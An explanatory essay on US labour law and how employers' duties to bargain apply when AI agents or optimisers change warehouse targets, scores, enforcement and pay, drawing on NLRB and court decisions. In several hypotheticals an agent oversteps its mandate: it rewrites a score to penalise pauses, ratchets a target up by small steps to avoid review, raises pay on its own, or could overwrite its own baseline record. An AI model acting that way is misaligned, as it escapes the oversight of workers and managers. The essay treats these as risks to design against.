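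### A formula, an optimiser and an agent that rewrites the rule

The Tecnocap union's proposal shows how to reduce an employer's discretion. If the number of critical production lines determines shift length, anyone who can count those lines can check the rota. Three versions of the warehouse agent leave the company with different amounts of discretion.

**A fixed, published formula.** The warehouse allows a picker 24 seconds to handle each item, plus 1.2 seconds for every metre between items. When items are 10 metres apart on average, each takes 36 seconds and the target is 100 an hour. When they are 8 metres apart, each takes 33.6 seconds and the target rises to 107. If the company bargained over the formula, or has used it long enough to make it a past practice, the new target just applies the existing rule to that day's distances. The Board approved a similar practice at the *Post-Tribune*,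 a newspaper that had always split health premiums with employees in fixed proportions and kept the same split when premiums rose.

The formula protects the company only if its inputs are largely outside the company's control. Walking distance depends on what customers order and where the warehouse shelves its stock. If the same agent decides where to shelve stock, it can raise the target by moving popular goods closer together. The higher target might be fair, since the pickers would walk less, but the company could no longer say that the target had simply followed the orders. It would have the same problem if the agent could choose which days' data to leave out.

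**An optimiser that sets weights within limits.** In this example, an optimiser, which is software that searches for the settings that best meet a stated objective, sets the weights in a performance score every Monday. Speed can count for 40 to 60 per cent of the score, and accuracy makes up the rest. Anyone who scores below 90 gets a warning. One picker scores 100 for speed and 80 for accuracy, and another scores 80 for speed and 100 for accuracy. With speed at 40 per cent, the fast picker gets 88 and a warning, while the accurate picker gets 92. With speed at 60 per cent, the scores are reversed and the accurate picker gets the warning.

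The company can argue that this is an established practice because the schedule, the limits and the objective stay the same and no manager chooses the weights. The law also allows some discretion. The *Wendt* majority rejected Kaplan's charge that it had disqualified every practice involving any discretion, and said that *Katz* rules out only "a large measure" of it. Courts have also treated merit-raise programmes as established terms when their timing and criteria were fixed and only the amounts were discretionary. A score that changes every Monday within published limits looks much like one of those programmes.

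The union can answer that those merit-raise cases support its position more than the company's. The employer had to keep the programme going, but it also had to bargain over the discretionary amount. Under the same rule, the company could keep the optimiser's Monday schedule and limits but would have to bargain over the weights. The limits are also wide enough that an adjustment within them can determine who gets a warning. And if the union cannot see how the optimiser arrived at 57 per cent, it cannot tell whether the company has departed from its usual practice, which is the problem the Supreme Court described in *Katz*.

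The union has the stronger argument about most optimisers that companies are likely to install. It does not help the company much that no manager picked the weight, because the company chose the objective and the software that optimises for it. The company would have a better case if it froze the objective and the software, kept the input data and let the union rerun the calculation, because the optimiser would then be a complicated formula. The union would also need an explanation it could give its members, since the Board objected to Tecnocap's long shifts partly because the union could not explain them. Narrower limits on the weight would help too, particularly if no weight within them could change who gets a warning.

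Suppose an agent finds that pickers who pause often tend to miss their targets, so it adds a penalty for pauses to the formula for their scores. Workers could not have known from the old rule that pauses would count. The company might argue, much as Tecnocap did about its shifts, that its agent has always adjusted the score to meet production needs. A long history of similar rewrites might have been a defence under *Raytheon*, but under the 2023 decisions each rewrite is a new decision. If the score affects pay or discipline, the employer has to bargain over the rewrite before the agent puts it into effect.

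### Stricter enforcement of the same target

An agent can also enforce a target more strictly without changing it. A dispute over stricter enforcement involved attorneys who draft decisions on veterans' appeals for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The case came under the statute that governs federal employees' labour relations, which the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) administers, so it does not bind private employers.

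The attorneys earned credits for the documents they drafted and needed 156 a year, or three a week. Supervisors tracked them on a chart that showed green for those on pace and yellow for those too far behind. In the first quarter an attorney could avoid yellow with 75 per cent of the credits due to date, and in the third quarter with 85 per cent, but everyone had to reach 156 by the end of the year. Ten weeks in, an attorney on pace would have had 30 credits, but 22.5 would have been enough to avoid yellow.

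Then the agency issued a new chart without the margin. An attorney who was half a credit behind was now marked yellow and could face a talk with a supervisor, which could lead to a lower performance rating. The annual quota stayed at 156. The agency said it had always tracked productivity weekly and that the chart was only a tool for managers.

The arbitrator, Blanca Torres, found that the agency had changed the attorneys' conditions of employment. The attorneys felt pressure to work unpaid overtime and to meet weekly goals even while on approved leave. Some fell behind because supervisors were slow to review their work, which delayed their credits. Torres ordered the agency to go back to the old way of enforcing the quota until it had bargained over the impact and implementation of the new way.

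In the FLRA's *United States Department of Veterans Affairs Board of Veterans Appeals* (2015), the Authority let Torres's award stand by two votes to one. The majority distinguished tracking credits weekly, which the agency had always done, from enforcing the goals more strictly, which Torres had found was new. It deferred to her on that disputed fact. The dissenting member, Patrick Pizzella, thought she had invented a past practice. He wrote that the charts had shown weekly goals since 2003, and that the union's request for her to introduce quarterly review implied that the agency had never had it. He also cited a 2011 ruling that the Patent Office did not have to bargain when it changed how often it reviewed progress towards production goals.

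Because the majority deferred to Torres's findings, the decision does not establish that stricter enforcement is always a change. Her reasoning is still persuasive where enforcement has consequences for workers. A manager who removes a written allowance and starts calling workers in sooner has changed how much work they must do by a given date, whereas checking the figures more often may not change anything that matters to them. The Phoenix warehouse decision, which covered penalties as well as quotas, supports the same conclusion for private employers.

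Employers can reasonably object that workers had no regular practice to rely on if supervisors overlooked missed targets only now and then, out of kindness or because they were busy. Enforcing the rule evenly might even be fairer. It is therefore important to find out how people applied a rule before an agent took over. The veterans' agency had put its margin on a chart, but many workplaces have allowances that exist only in supervisors' habits.

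An agent could remove the allowance for slow hours just by measuring more often. Suppose a picker with a target of 100 items an hour and a warning line at 90 collects 88 items in one hour and 112 in the next, for an average of exactly 100. The slow hour does not matter if the company judges people on their weekly average, but it earns a warning if the agent checks every hour. An agent should therefore not change the measuring period without consultation.

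### Model updates and new objectives

A rule can also change without anyone editing it if the software behind it changes. The published formula is fairly safe from this, since any program that does the arithmetic correctly gives the same answer. But if a model estimates the distances, a new version of the model could raise the target while the formula stays the same.

The optimiser is much more exposed to updates. Given last month's data, the old version might have set the speed weight at 45 per cent and the new one might set it at 58. Both figures are within the limits, but the careful picker's score falls from 91 to 88.4, low enough for a warning. The supplier may have described the update as routine maintenance, but it affects this worker in the same way as a manager changing the weights by hand.

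Before installing an update, a company can check whether it changes a work rule by running the old and new versions on the same past data. If the targets, scores and warnings are identical, the company can record the update and install it. If they differ, it should treat the update as a proposed change to the rule. Two versions may produce the same results for an ordinary month but different ones in the December rush, so including past busy periods in the test data would help.

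A new objective counts as a change without any such test. If managers tell the optimiser to minimise labour cost per order when it used to maximise the share of orders sent on time, they have changed the criterion for every later decision, even if the first Monday's weights happen to come out the same. In the merit-raise cases, the employer had to keep applying the same criteria. The same goes for an agent that takes its objective from written instructions, where adding "prioritise speed" to a prompt may affect its decisions more than changing a number would. These are inferences from cases about human managers, but a company that ignored them could alter any work rule by replacing the software that applies it.

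### The baseline record

All these comparisons require a reliable account of the earlier rule. The employer has the burden of proving a past practice, so it bears the risk if nobody can reconstruct what the agent was doing six months ago. A company should therefore keep a baseline record for every setting that affects workers. The entries below are for the pickers' target under the published formula.

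| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | Hourly picking target, day shift |
| Value | 107 today; 100 when the union was last consulted |
| Formula | 3,600 divided by (24 + 1.2 × average metres between items), recalculated daily |
| Model version | Distances estimated by version 4.2 of the routing model |
| Use in discipline | Warning if a picker's weekly average is below 90 per cent of target |
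| Date last consulted | 14 September 2026, with the union's warehouse committee |

For an optimiser, the formula entry should also include the objective and the limits. The discipline entry should include any allowance that supervisors make in practice, even if it isn't in a written policy. If the setting has no disciplinary use, the record should include that fact, so that a later decision to use it that way is easy to spot.

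The value needs two figures, the current setting and the last consulted setting, because the current one may be a poor baseline for the next change. The last consulted setting is the value or rule in place when workers' representatives were last consulted. If people set a target by hand at 100 and an agent has since moved it to 104, the company should measure a proposed 106 from 100. For the published formula, the last consulted setting is the formula itself, so a rise in the target from 100 to 107 on a day of short distances does not depart from it. Cutting the handling allowance from 24 seconds to 22 would depart from it, even on a day when longer distances lowered the target.

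The agent should be able to read the record but not edit it. Otherwise it could overwrite both the old and new values. The company should update the consultation date only after a consultation, and should keep the earlier entries because they may be its only evidence that it had a regular practice.

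## Measuring whether a change is large enough

A baseline record can show that a setting has changed, but an employer doesn't have to bargain over a change unless it is "material, substantial and significant". The Board and the courts apply that phrase as a whole. The Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes these cases, has to prove that a change meets this test.

The General Counsel's burden of proof isn't especially heavy. In the NLRB's *800 River Road Operating Company, LLC d/b/a Care One at New Milford* (2020), a nursing and rehabilitation centre had cut its employees' paid week from 40 hours to 37.5. They lost 6.25 per cent of their paid time, or half an hour a day over a five-day week. The Board required proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a material change was more likely than not, and found that the cut met this standard. It ruled for the employer on the main issue,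 which suggests that this finding didn't come from a bias against the employer.

Employers may make minor changes on their own, but the NLRB warns them not to assume it will agree that a change is minor. Judges disagree too. In *El Paso Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, a partly dissenting judge thought the company had not changed its break policy, because a supervisor had only made a suggestion and employees soon ignored it without any direct consequences. A warehouse might say the same about an agent that suggests a faster way to pack a box, but the argument would fail if the agent lowered workers' scores for ignoring its suggestions.

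### The Hilton Anchorage

An employer can make work harder without changing the quota. The Hilton Anchorage, a hotel in Alaska with about 600 rooms, required its housekeepers to clean 17 rooms in an eight-hour shift, with exceptions for some types of room and for long distances between rooms. It paid them $4.95 for each room above the quota. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *CP Anchorage Hotel 2, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024), the hotel began renovating in February 2018 and replaced the showers in about 300 rooms, but kept the quota at 17.

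The old showers were bathtubs with curtains. Housekeepers sprayed and wiped the curtains, and if one was dirty they tied it in a knot for someone else to replace. The new showers had glass walls that had to be free of streaks. Housekeepers had to clean both sides of the glass, the track under the sliding door and the narrow gap where the panels overlapped, and remove and clean a metal drain cover. The hotel also put sofa beds in more rooms, bought longer and heavier pillows, and added a pillow to each double bed.

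The opinion doesn't say how much longer a renovated room took to clean, so this example assumes three extra minutes per room and a 480-minute shift spent entirely on cleaning. Before the renovation, a housekeeper meeting the 17-room quota had 28.2 minutes for each room. At 31.2 minutes each, she could clean about 15.4 rooms in the same shift. Cleaning all 17 would take another 51 minutes, the same increase in work as raising the quota to almost 19 without renovating the rooms. A housekeeper who used to clean 19 rooms, and so earned $9.90 in bonuses, would now finish only about 17 and earn no bonus.

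Two days after the renovation began, the union asked what it involved and whether the housekeepers' work would change. The company replied that the number of glass showers was "to be determined" and that work requirements should stay the same. In June the union asked which rooms would get the new showers and how big the glass was. The company sent a photograph and measurements in July, after the union repeated its request, and said it was still deciding which rooms to convert.

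In November the union tried again, asking which rooms or floors were affected, who would clean the glass, with what tools and after what training. It also asked for time-and-motion studies, which measure how long each part of a job takes, before any housekeeper had to do the work. In January 2019 the company answered that it was renovating about 300 showers "throughout both towers", that "staff" would clean them, and that it would provide various products and tools. It did not believe the rooms took longer to clean. It offered to meet about any concerns but never answered the question about training.

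In February three housekeepers complained that they had to clean 17 rooms with glass showers while some colleagues were not meeting their quotas. The company called the housekeepers together and had them sign a reminder that missing the quota could lead to discipline, including dismissal. About a month later, a group of them told the company that cleaning the glass caused pain. The company promised training and new tools, but nothing in the record showed that any training took place.

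In September 2022 the Board found that the hotel had unlawfully changed the housekeepers' duties, threatened them with discipline and failed to give the union the information it needed. The members split two to one on the workload and the threats (NLRB, 2022). The dissenter, John Ring, thought the hotel had fulfilled its duty to bargain.

On appeal, the company argued that the heavier workload was only an effect of the renovation, which it could decide on alone. It said it therefore had to notify the union only of the renovation, and bargain over the effects only if the union asked. It also argued that failing to bargain over effects could not justify an order to undo the change and repay the housekeepers' losses.

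The D.C. Circuit rejected all of this in April 2024. An employer must give the union notice and a chance to bargain before making a material change that it could reasonably have foreseen, even when the change is only an effect. The union has to ask to bargain only after it has received timely notice. This union learned the number of new showers ten months after it first asked, when one tower had been finished for almost two months, and the company kept insisting that the workload had not changed. The union could not be expected to request bargaining over a change whose size it did not know. The court did not choose between the two labels because the company had violated its duty under either one. It also held that the Board may order an employer to reverse a change and repay losses in an effects case.

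The court found ample evidence that this set of changes was material. It reviews the Board's findings deferentially, so it did not decide that every new shower is a material change. The Board had counted the showers, pillows and sofa beds together, which matters for an agent that makes many changes at once.

The case also shows why checking the quota alone is not enough. Suppose an agent starts requiring delivery drivers to photograph every parcel on the doorstep, which takes 15 seconds. Over 120 stops, that adds half an hour to a shift without changing the number of stops. A review trigger, a written condition that holds an agent's proposed change until a person has taken a stated step, should therefore account for workload, pay and discipline as well as the setting the agent alters.

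### Changes nobody could foresee

Four months before its Anchorage decision, the Board ruled for a hotel in another case about housekeepers' work. The Jewel, a hotel in Manhattan, bought new king-size pillows two months after its workers voted to unionise. The pillows turned out to be puffier than the old ones and hard to push into the existing cases. The law firm Shawe Rosenthal's *Hotel Did Not Need to Bargain Over Puffier Pillows, says NLRB* reports that a judge found the work had become slower and more onerous and that the hotel should have bargained over this effect.

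The Board reversed the judge because the hotel could not have foreseen the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2022), a brief report on the decision, adds a second reason, that the union did not try to bargain once both sides knew about the problem. The Board did not hold that stuffing pillows was too trivial to bargain over, and only Marvin Kaplan would have found the change immaterial (NLRB, 2022). In the same case, the Board found that the hotel violated the law by limiting paid holiday to two weeks a year without bargaining.

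A company that uses an AI agent will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen a change's effects. If the agent simulated a new shelf layout and forecast that each pick would take two seconds longer, the forecast would be good evidence that the company could have foreseen the extra work. Switching the forecasts off to avoid creating such evidence is unlikely to help the company, because the Board asks what an employer could reasonably have anticipated.

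### Small steps from a moving baseline

Suppose a warehouse lets its agent raise the picking target, initially 100 items an hour, by no more than 1 per cent a week. If the agent raises it by the full 1 per cent each week, the target is 101 after one week, a change few pickers would notice. Because each increase builds on the last, after 26 weeks the target is 100 × 1.01²⁶, or about 129.5, which is almost 30 per cent higher even though the agent never exceeded its weekly limit.

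An agent that raises a target by 1 per cent each week would never be stopped by a rule against changes above 5 per cent if the rule compared each target with the previous week's. If the rule compared each target with the last one workers were consulted on, which was 100, it would stop the agent in the fifth week, when the target would reach 105.1.

Small changes to different settings can also add up. Suppose the agent raises the target from 100 to 104 items an hour, and later moves the warning line from 90 per cent of target to 94 per cent. Neither change reaches 5 per cent on its own. But pickers who used to get a warning below 90 items an hour now get one below 97.8, a rise of 8.6 per cent. The company needs to calculate the change in this threshold, since the threshold determines who gets a warning.

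The legal argument for adding up small steps is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The Board assessed the Anchorage changes together, and in the Phoenix warehouse case Kennedy had refused to let an employer use a quota it never bargained over as the starting point for small adjustments. Neither case involved small weekly changes made by software. An employer could also have a good explanation for a 30 per cent rise. Better carts and a layout that puts popular goods closer together might let pickers reach 130 with no more effort than 100 used to take. When the trigger stops the agent, the employer should give the workers' representatives that explanation and the measurements that support it.

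### Averages and the people above them

An average can make a change look smaller than it is for the people it affects most. At the Hilton Anchorage, about half the rooms had new glass showers. If each of those rooms took three more minutes to clean, the average across the hotel would rise by only 1.5 minutes per room, or 5.3 per cent. A housekeeper whose 17 rooms all had the new showers would have 10.6 per cent more work, while one with none of them would have no extra work. A consultation trigger set at a 10 per cent rise in the average would not be met, even though three housekeepers complained in February 2019.

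A change can greatly increase some workers' load without moving the average. Suppose ten pickers each lift 40 heavy items a shift, 400 in total. To save walking time, an agent starts giving most of the heavy items to whoever is already in that aisle. Two pickers now lift 120 each, three times as many as before, and the other eight lift 20 each. The total is still 400, so the average is still 40.

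The company should therefore measure the change for the most affected workers, for each shift and job classification, and for everyone together. It should also measure over a period long enough to even out ordinary daily variation in a picker's load, because people would soon ignore a trigger that reacted to every heavy day. But a weekly total can miss a real change. If the warehouse rotated the heavy aisle so that everyone worked there one day in five, each picker would lift 120 heavy items that day and 20 on each of the other four. The weekly total would still be 200, but 120 heavy lifts in one shift could be a safety problem, so the company would need a daily limit too.

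### A pay rise without bargaining

*Katz* covered pay rises as well as cuts, and in 2026 the Board applied the same rule to GE Appliances. In late 2021, the company was struggling to staff its factory complex in Louisville, Kentucky, where roughly 6,000 people worked, and in one September week it was 476 workers short. Managers found from online job adverts that local production jobs paid $17.57 an hour on average, while the company's starting wage was about $15.50.

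On 29 September the company told the union, and at almost the same time the workers, that pay would rise the following week. The newest employees would get $1.50 more an hour and others 50 cents or $1. Some would also get a higher supplement for evening and night shifts. About 400 of the most senior workers, who already earned $25 an hour or more, would get no raise. The union had suggested raises earlier that month, but the company had not negotiated over them.

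In *GE Appliances, A Haier Company* (2026), the NLRB upheld a judge's finding that the company had broken the law by changing wages without bargaining and by modifying, without the union's consent, a contract that fixed wages until 2024. The company argued that its staffing shortage was an emergency. The judge replied that the shortage had lasted for months, so it was neither sudden nor unforeseen, and that economic pressure could not excuse changing a contract term anyway.

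According to Bloomberg Law's *GE Appliances Illegally Changed Pay Without Union, NLRB Says* (2026), the union and the General Counsel also alleged that the company had left senior workers out of the raises to weaken the union, because those workers were more likely to pay dues. The ruling on the raises did not depend on the company's motive.

The Board ordered the company to withdraw the raises only if the union asked it to. It refused to order the company to extend them to everyone, which would have meant changing Board precedent. David Prouty, one of the three members, pointed out that this left the union to choose between accepting an unlawful raise and asking the company to cut union members' pay.

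An agent told to fill vacant shifts could repeat the company's mistake in one evening by reading the same kind of job adverts, finding which roles were underpaid and raising their rates. A pay trigger should therefore stop raises as well as cuts, and the notice it sends to a person should list who would get the raise and who would not.

### Choosing what to measure

A company could measure the size of a change by the percentage change in a setting, the extra working time, the effect on earnings or the number of people facing discipline. The table applies these measures to four changes. The picking target figures are based on an assumed group of 50 pickers on hourly pay who work 7.5 hours a shift. Three of the assumed group are below the old warning line of 90 items an hour, and 11 are below the new one of about 97. The Anchorage row uses the earlier assumption of three extra minutes a room,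 and the Care One row is based on the assumption that hourly pay stayed the same.

| Change | Setting | Working time | Earnings | Discipline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking target rises from 100 to 108 | Up 8% | 36 more minutes of work per shift at the old pace | No change | Pickers below the warning line rise from 6% to 22% |
| Hilton Anchorage renovates showers | Quota unchanged | Up to 51 more minutes of work per shift | A housekeeper who cleaned 19 rooms loses $9.90 a shift | More housekeepers risk missing the quota |
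| GE Appliances raises starting pay by $1.50 | Up about 9.7% | No change | $12 more per eight-hour shift | No change |
| Care One shortens the paid week | Down 6.25% | 2.5 fewer paid hours a week | Down 6.25% | No change |

Each measure misses at least one of these changes. A company that watched only earnings would miss the higher picking target, and one that watched only its settings would miss the showers.

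Percentages are the easiest measure to automate, but the result depends heavily on how the company calculates them. If an agent raises the weight of lateness in a performance score from 2 per cent to 3, the increase is either one percentage point or 50 per cent. Percentages also can't describe a new rule, such as a ban on sitting down between orders. Some changes, including any new ground for discipline, should go to a person regardless of their measured size.

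If a company measures changes in working time, it can add the minutes for glass, pillows and sofa beds into one total, which it could not do with percentages. But it needs decent estimates of how long tasks take, and these are a poor measure of physical strain. The housekeepers in Anchorage complained of pain as well as lost time. A company that uses time as its main measure should also ask workers whether the job has become physically harder.

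Earnings are easy to check from payroll, and lost bonuses can reveal extra work that no one has timed. But many workers are paid the same hourly rate however fast they work, so a heavier workload may never show up in their wages.

The discipline rate can show how serious a change is for the workers closest to being disciplined, as it does for the pickers. But if the company waits for actual warnings, it will learn this too late. It can find out earlier by applying the proposed rule to last month's records and counting who would have received a warning. Even this count can miss the extra effort the change demands, because pickers may speed up to protect their jobs and so keep the warning rate low.

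A rise in warnings doesn't prove that the rules have changed. In *Care One*, the NLRB held that an employer need not bargain before disciplining individuals under an existing policy, even if the policy leaves it some discretion. That part of the decision drew on *Raytheon*, which the Board has since overruled. If more pickers receive warnings because more arrive late under an unchanged lateness rule, the company may have nothing to bargain over. It should still find out why warnings rose, because an agent could cause the same increase by moving the start of the shift by 15 minutes.

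The law sets no numerical threshold for any of these measures. *Care One* treated a 6.25 per cent cut in paid hours as material, but it did not establish that a 6 per cent cut would be safe or that 6.25 per cent is the threshold for workload. The federal sector has no figure either. The FLRA at first required a "substantial impact" before a change triggered bargaining, but in 1985 it lowered the threshold to anything "more than de minimis", or more than trivial. A company may choose to have its agent stop at changes of 5 per cent, but it could still have to bargain over a change of 4 per cent. It can reasonably start with low thresholds, count how often they stop unimportant changes, and ask the workers' representatives before raising the thresholds.

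## What a management-rights clause allows an agent to do

An employer can make even a large change to a bargainable subject on its own if the union has already agreed to allow it, usually through a management-rights clause. A typical clause gives the company the right "to make shop rules and regulations" and to assign work, subcontract it and change equipment. If a manager could use one of these powers to change a target, the company could presumably have an agent do it instead. Employers and unions mostly disagree about how specific the clause has to be.

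The Board has used two tests. The contract coverage test lets the company make a change that falls within the clause's ordinary meaning, even if the clause doesn't name the change. The clear and unmistakable waiver test requires the company to show that the union specifically gave up bargaining over that kind of change. The Board applied the waiver test for about 70 years, switched to contract coverage in MV Transportation in 2019, and switched back in December 2024.

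### Cameras as "changes in equipment"

The 2024 case was about Endurance Environmental Solutions, which hauls waste to landfills. In August 2020 the company decided to put a road-facing and a driver-facing camera in each of its 400 trucks, including the five or six that union members drove from Florence, Kentucky. According to the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), the system recorded video and sound continuously, but permanently kept only the ten seconds before and five seconds after an event such as hard braking, speeding or a collision. An outside reviewer watched the clip for behaviour such as texting and gave the event a score. The company then decided whether to coach or discipline the driver.

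That month the safety manager, Kevin Blackwell, asked the general manager whether the company had to notify the union. The general manager replied that it would have to take the plan to all its union divisions, but nobody did. The union found out in January 2021 from its own members, after a regional manager had visited to tell them about the cameras. When the union demanded bargaining, Blackwell answered that none had been "deemed necessary". In his next letter he said he welcomed discussion, but he left in a sentence, crossed out but still legible, saying that "bargaining at the expense of safety" could not be a starting point.

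The company relied on a clause in its 2018–2021 contract that let it "implement changes in equipment". The judge who first heard the case applied contract coverage, the test then in force, and accepted this defence, reasoning that trucks are equipment and that putting a camera in one changes it. He also concluded that the union had given up its right to bargain over the cameras' effects on drivers.

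The Board reversed him by three votes to one. It restored the waiver test and looked for evidence that the union had knowingly agreed to let the company film drivers. The clause did not mention surveillance, recordings or their use in discipline. There was no evidence that either side had raised cameras in contract negotiations, or that the company had an established practice of monitoring these drivers. Blackwell had not cited the clause when the union first objected. The Board ordered the company to bargain over both the cameras and their effects if the union asked.

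Kaplan dissented because he thought the company had not yet changed anything for the union members, as a pandemic supply shortage had kept the cameras out of their trucks. The majority replied that the company had bought the system, announced it to the workers and refused to bargain, and that Blackwell had called the decision "a done deal". A warehouse could be in the same position if its agent told pickers on Wednesday that their target would rise the following Monday, and managers then refused the union's request to bargain.

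The judge's reading shows how broadly a word's ordinary meaning can apply. A handheld scanner is also equipment, so a company with this clause might have claimed the right to install scanner software that timed every pause between picks.

### The case for each test

The best argument for contract coverage is that the union received something in exchange for the clause. Suppose a union lets a company set shift times in return for an extra 50 cents an hour. If the Board later decides that the clause wasn't specific enough for a new shift, the union keeps the 50 cents and gets back part of what it sold. The D.C. Circuit took this view in a 1993 case about the Postal Service. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to “Clear and Unmistakable Waiver” Test* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that if a contract covers a matter, "the union has exercised its bargaining right" and waiver is irrelevant. The court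 held that the Postal Service could cut employees' hours without bargaining because its clause gave it the power to assign employees, choose its methods and keep its operations efficient.

*Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, the NLRB's announcement of its 2019 decision, cites the courts' rejection of the waiver test as a reason for dropping it. The majority also thought the test unfair because the Board applied extra scrutiny only to contract terms that favoured employers. MV Transportation's clause covered staffing, schedules, work hours, shifts and equipment, among other things, and the law firm Littler reports that the Board approved all five changes the company had made on its own.

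Supporters of the waiver test point out that the right to bargain comes from a statute. The Supreme Court requires clear language before it finds that a union has waived other statutory rights, such as employees' right to take discrimination claims to court. In 1967, it also upheld the Board's approach to bargaining rights. C & C Plywood's contract had a clause that let the company pay a premium to "any particular employee" for special skill or aptitude, and the company had used the clause to introduce premium pay for a whole job classification. The Court agreed with the Board that the union had not consented to this.

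The *Endurance* majority also considered how each test affects negotiations. If broad wording is enough, employers will hold out for the broadest they can get, and unions will have to foresee and exclude every possible use. If the Board requires specific wording, the two sides can settle what matters to them now and bargain over the rest when it comes up.

That argument is especially strong for AI agents. A union that let management make "changes in the content of jobs" in 2018 was probably thinking of occasional decisions by people, and had little reason to consider software making such changes every night. Contract coverage is more persuasive when the clause names the subject. For example, a union that has agreed that the company can change shifts should expect it to do so.

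The 2019 majority exaggerated when it called the waiver test "all but impossible to meet". In *Endurance*, the NLRB listed 12 decisions between 1981 and 2017 in which it had found a waiver, including one based on a right to "schedule and change working hours, shifts and days off". But it has not been very consistent about how specific a clause must be. In 1984 it decided that a right to discipline people for "neglect of duty" allowed an employer to change its absenteeism policy, but it later held that a right to issue, enforce and change company rules did not allow an employer to start drug testing.

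### "Establish production standards"

Suppose the warehouse company's contract gives it the right to "establish production standards" and contains nothing else about the pace of work. The company's agent raises the picking target from 100 items an hour to 108.

Under contract coverage, the company would probably win. A picking target is a production standard in the ordinary sense, and raising it looks like establishing a new one. The union's best reply is that "establishing" a standard could mean setting one that people can rely on, which hardly describes a target that changes every hour. That reply would be weaker against a single increase.

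The waiver test makes the case much closer. Unlike Endurance's clause, the warehouse's clause names the subject of the change. It also resembles one that let United Technologies set and enforce its own rules on production, discipline, efficiency and safety. In 1987 the Board found that the union there had waived bargaining over changes to the disciplinary procedure. But that clause named discipline, which the warehouse's does not. It's also unclear whether a right to establish standards includes a right to keep revising them, and the company has the burden of proof.

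Records of the contract talks could help either side. The Board finds a waiver in bargaining history only if there is evidence that the parties "fully discussed and consciously explored" the issue and that the union knowingly conceded it. If the minutes show that the company planned to review targets every spring and the union accepted this, they support a yearly review. They would be poor evidence that the union had accepted changes at other times, such as two in the morning.

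The table gives the likely result for four changes the agent might make under the same clause. These are predictions, since none of the decisions above involved software that chose its own settings.

| What the agent changes | Contract coverage | Clear and unmistakable waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the target once, from 100 to 108 | Probably allowed | Uncertain, though naming the subject helps the company |
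| Resets the target every hour | Arguable either way | Probably needs bargaining, unless the parties discussed continual changes |
| Moves the warning line from 90 to 94 per cent of target | Probably needs bargaining, unless another clause covers discipline | Needs bargaining |
| Starts penalising pauses between scans | Arguable if a pause limit counts as a production standard | Needs bargaining |

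The results in the third row are similar because contract coverage protects only the changes that the clause covers. The National Law Review's *Changing Course* explains that if the contract does not cover a material change to a mandatory subject, the employer must still prove a clear waiver or find some other excuse. But a second clause could change the result. The same article reports that under the 2019 test, broad enough language could let an employer introduce attendance and safety rules, or revise its disciplinary policies, without bargaining.

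Even if the clause lets the company raise the target, the company may have to bargain over the effects, such as the higher warning line. The NLRB treats the decision and its effects as separate subjects, and wrote in *Endurance* that it would require specific language giving up the right to bargain over each. The D.C. and Seventh Circuits instead presume that if the contract covers the decision, the employer need not bargain over the effects, unless the contract or the bargaining history treats them separately. Whether the company must discuss the warnings could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

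### The law in late 2026

The Board may soon change tests again. In her August 2026 memo, Carey, its General Counsel, wrote that she had already argued against *Endurance* before an administrative law judge and would urge the Board to return to the 2019 test. That case, which involves the industrial cleaning company HPC Industrial Group, has since reached the Board. The NLRB's docket for *Hpc Industrial Group, LLC, formerly known as Hydrochem Industrial Cleaning LLC* lists it as open, with the latest brief dated 24 October 2026. A decision could come at any time, so the docket is worth checking before relying on a management-rights clause.

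Republicans have held a three-to-one majority on the Board since 7 August. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* explains that the third seat matters because, by tradition, the Board overrules a precedent only if three members vote to do so. With two Republicans and one Democrat, the Board left the most disputed precedents alone for most of 2026. Taft expects the Board to overrule *Endurance*, but thinks it will reverse precedents case by case over 12 to 24 months. David Prouty, who voted with the majority in *Endurance*, is still a member and is likely to dissent.

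The new majority's first reversal, the September decision on workers' outbursts, rested on procedural findings, so it is only a limited guide to what the majority will do about bargaining. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* reports that those findings left the Board's view of outbursts uncertain but might make some other precedents easier to challenge.

Overruling *Endurance* would not settle which test applies, because the courts are divided. The D.C., First, Second and Seventh Circuits apply contract coverage, according to Littler, while six others have accepted the waiver test. An employer that loses before the Board can take its case to the D.C. Circuit wherever the dispute arose. In 2016 that court sanctioned the Board for repeatedly defending the waiver test there without asking the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. The *Endurance* majority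 relied heavily on courts deferring to the Board's reading of the Act. Taft notes that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, appeals courts will decide for themselves whether the Board's reading is right, and would do the same if the Board revived contract coverage.

The Board's test for whether a contract allows a change can itself change while the contract is in force. Endurance signed its contract in 2018, when the Board applied the waiver test, and bought its cameras in 2020, when the Board applied contract coverage. The Board issued its final ruling in 2024, under the waiver test again. It left open whether to apply that test in every pending case. Its chairman at the time, Lauren McFerran, was willing to consider evidence that an employer and union had relied on the 2019 contract coverage test when they negotiated.

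Although Kaplan has long favoured contract coverage, he warned employers in the August 2026 Jackson Lewis podcast not to assume that a management-rights clause is broad enough to cover AI. Most contracts he had seen had no specific language on AI. He also doubted that a company could win sole authority over AI in its next contract "unless the union is asleep on the other side of the table". He recommended involving the union in choosing and testing the system.

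His advice makes sense even for a company that expects *Endurance* to be overturned. If the company lets its agent raise targets now and the Board keeps the waiver test, the company may have to reverse the changes and compensate the workers it disciplined, as the Phoenix warehouse did.

### Terms the contract fixes

If the contract itself sets a term, the employer has even less freedom to change it. Under Section 8(d), neither side has to discuss changing such a term while the contract is in force. The employer needs the union's consent to make the change, even after bargaining reaches an impasse.

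Three Texas symphony orchestras that the Board treated as one employer broke this rule by changing the wage and emergency terms of their master agreement with the musicians' union. Bloomberg Law reported in May 2026 that the Board upheld a judge's ruling against the orchestras. The union had no duty to bargain over the proposed changes, and the orchestras had no right to make them without its agreement.

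Suppose an appendix to the warehouse contract sets the picking target at 100 items an hour until 2028. The company could offer a bonus and better carts in return for a target of 108, but the union could decline to discuss it, and the agent would then have to leave the target at 100. A general right to "establish production standards" would be a weak basis for changing a specific figure in the contract. Endurance's clause, for example, expressly barred the company from using its management rights to override other parts of the contract.

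The two kinds of case also differ in proof and remedy. An employer accused of making a unilateral change has to prove that the contract allowed the change. If the employer can't, the Board orders it to bargain. In a contract-modification case, the General Counsel has to prove the violation before the Board orders the employer to follow the contract.

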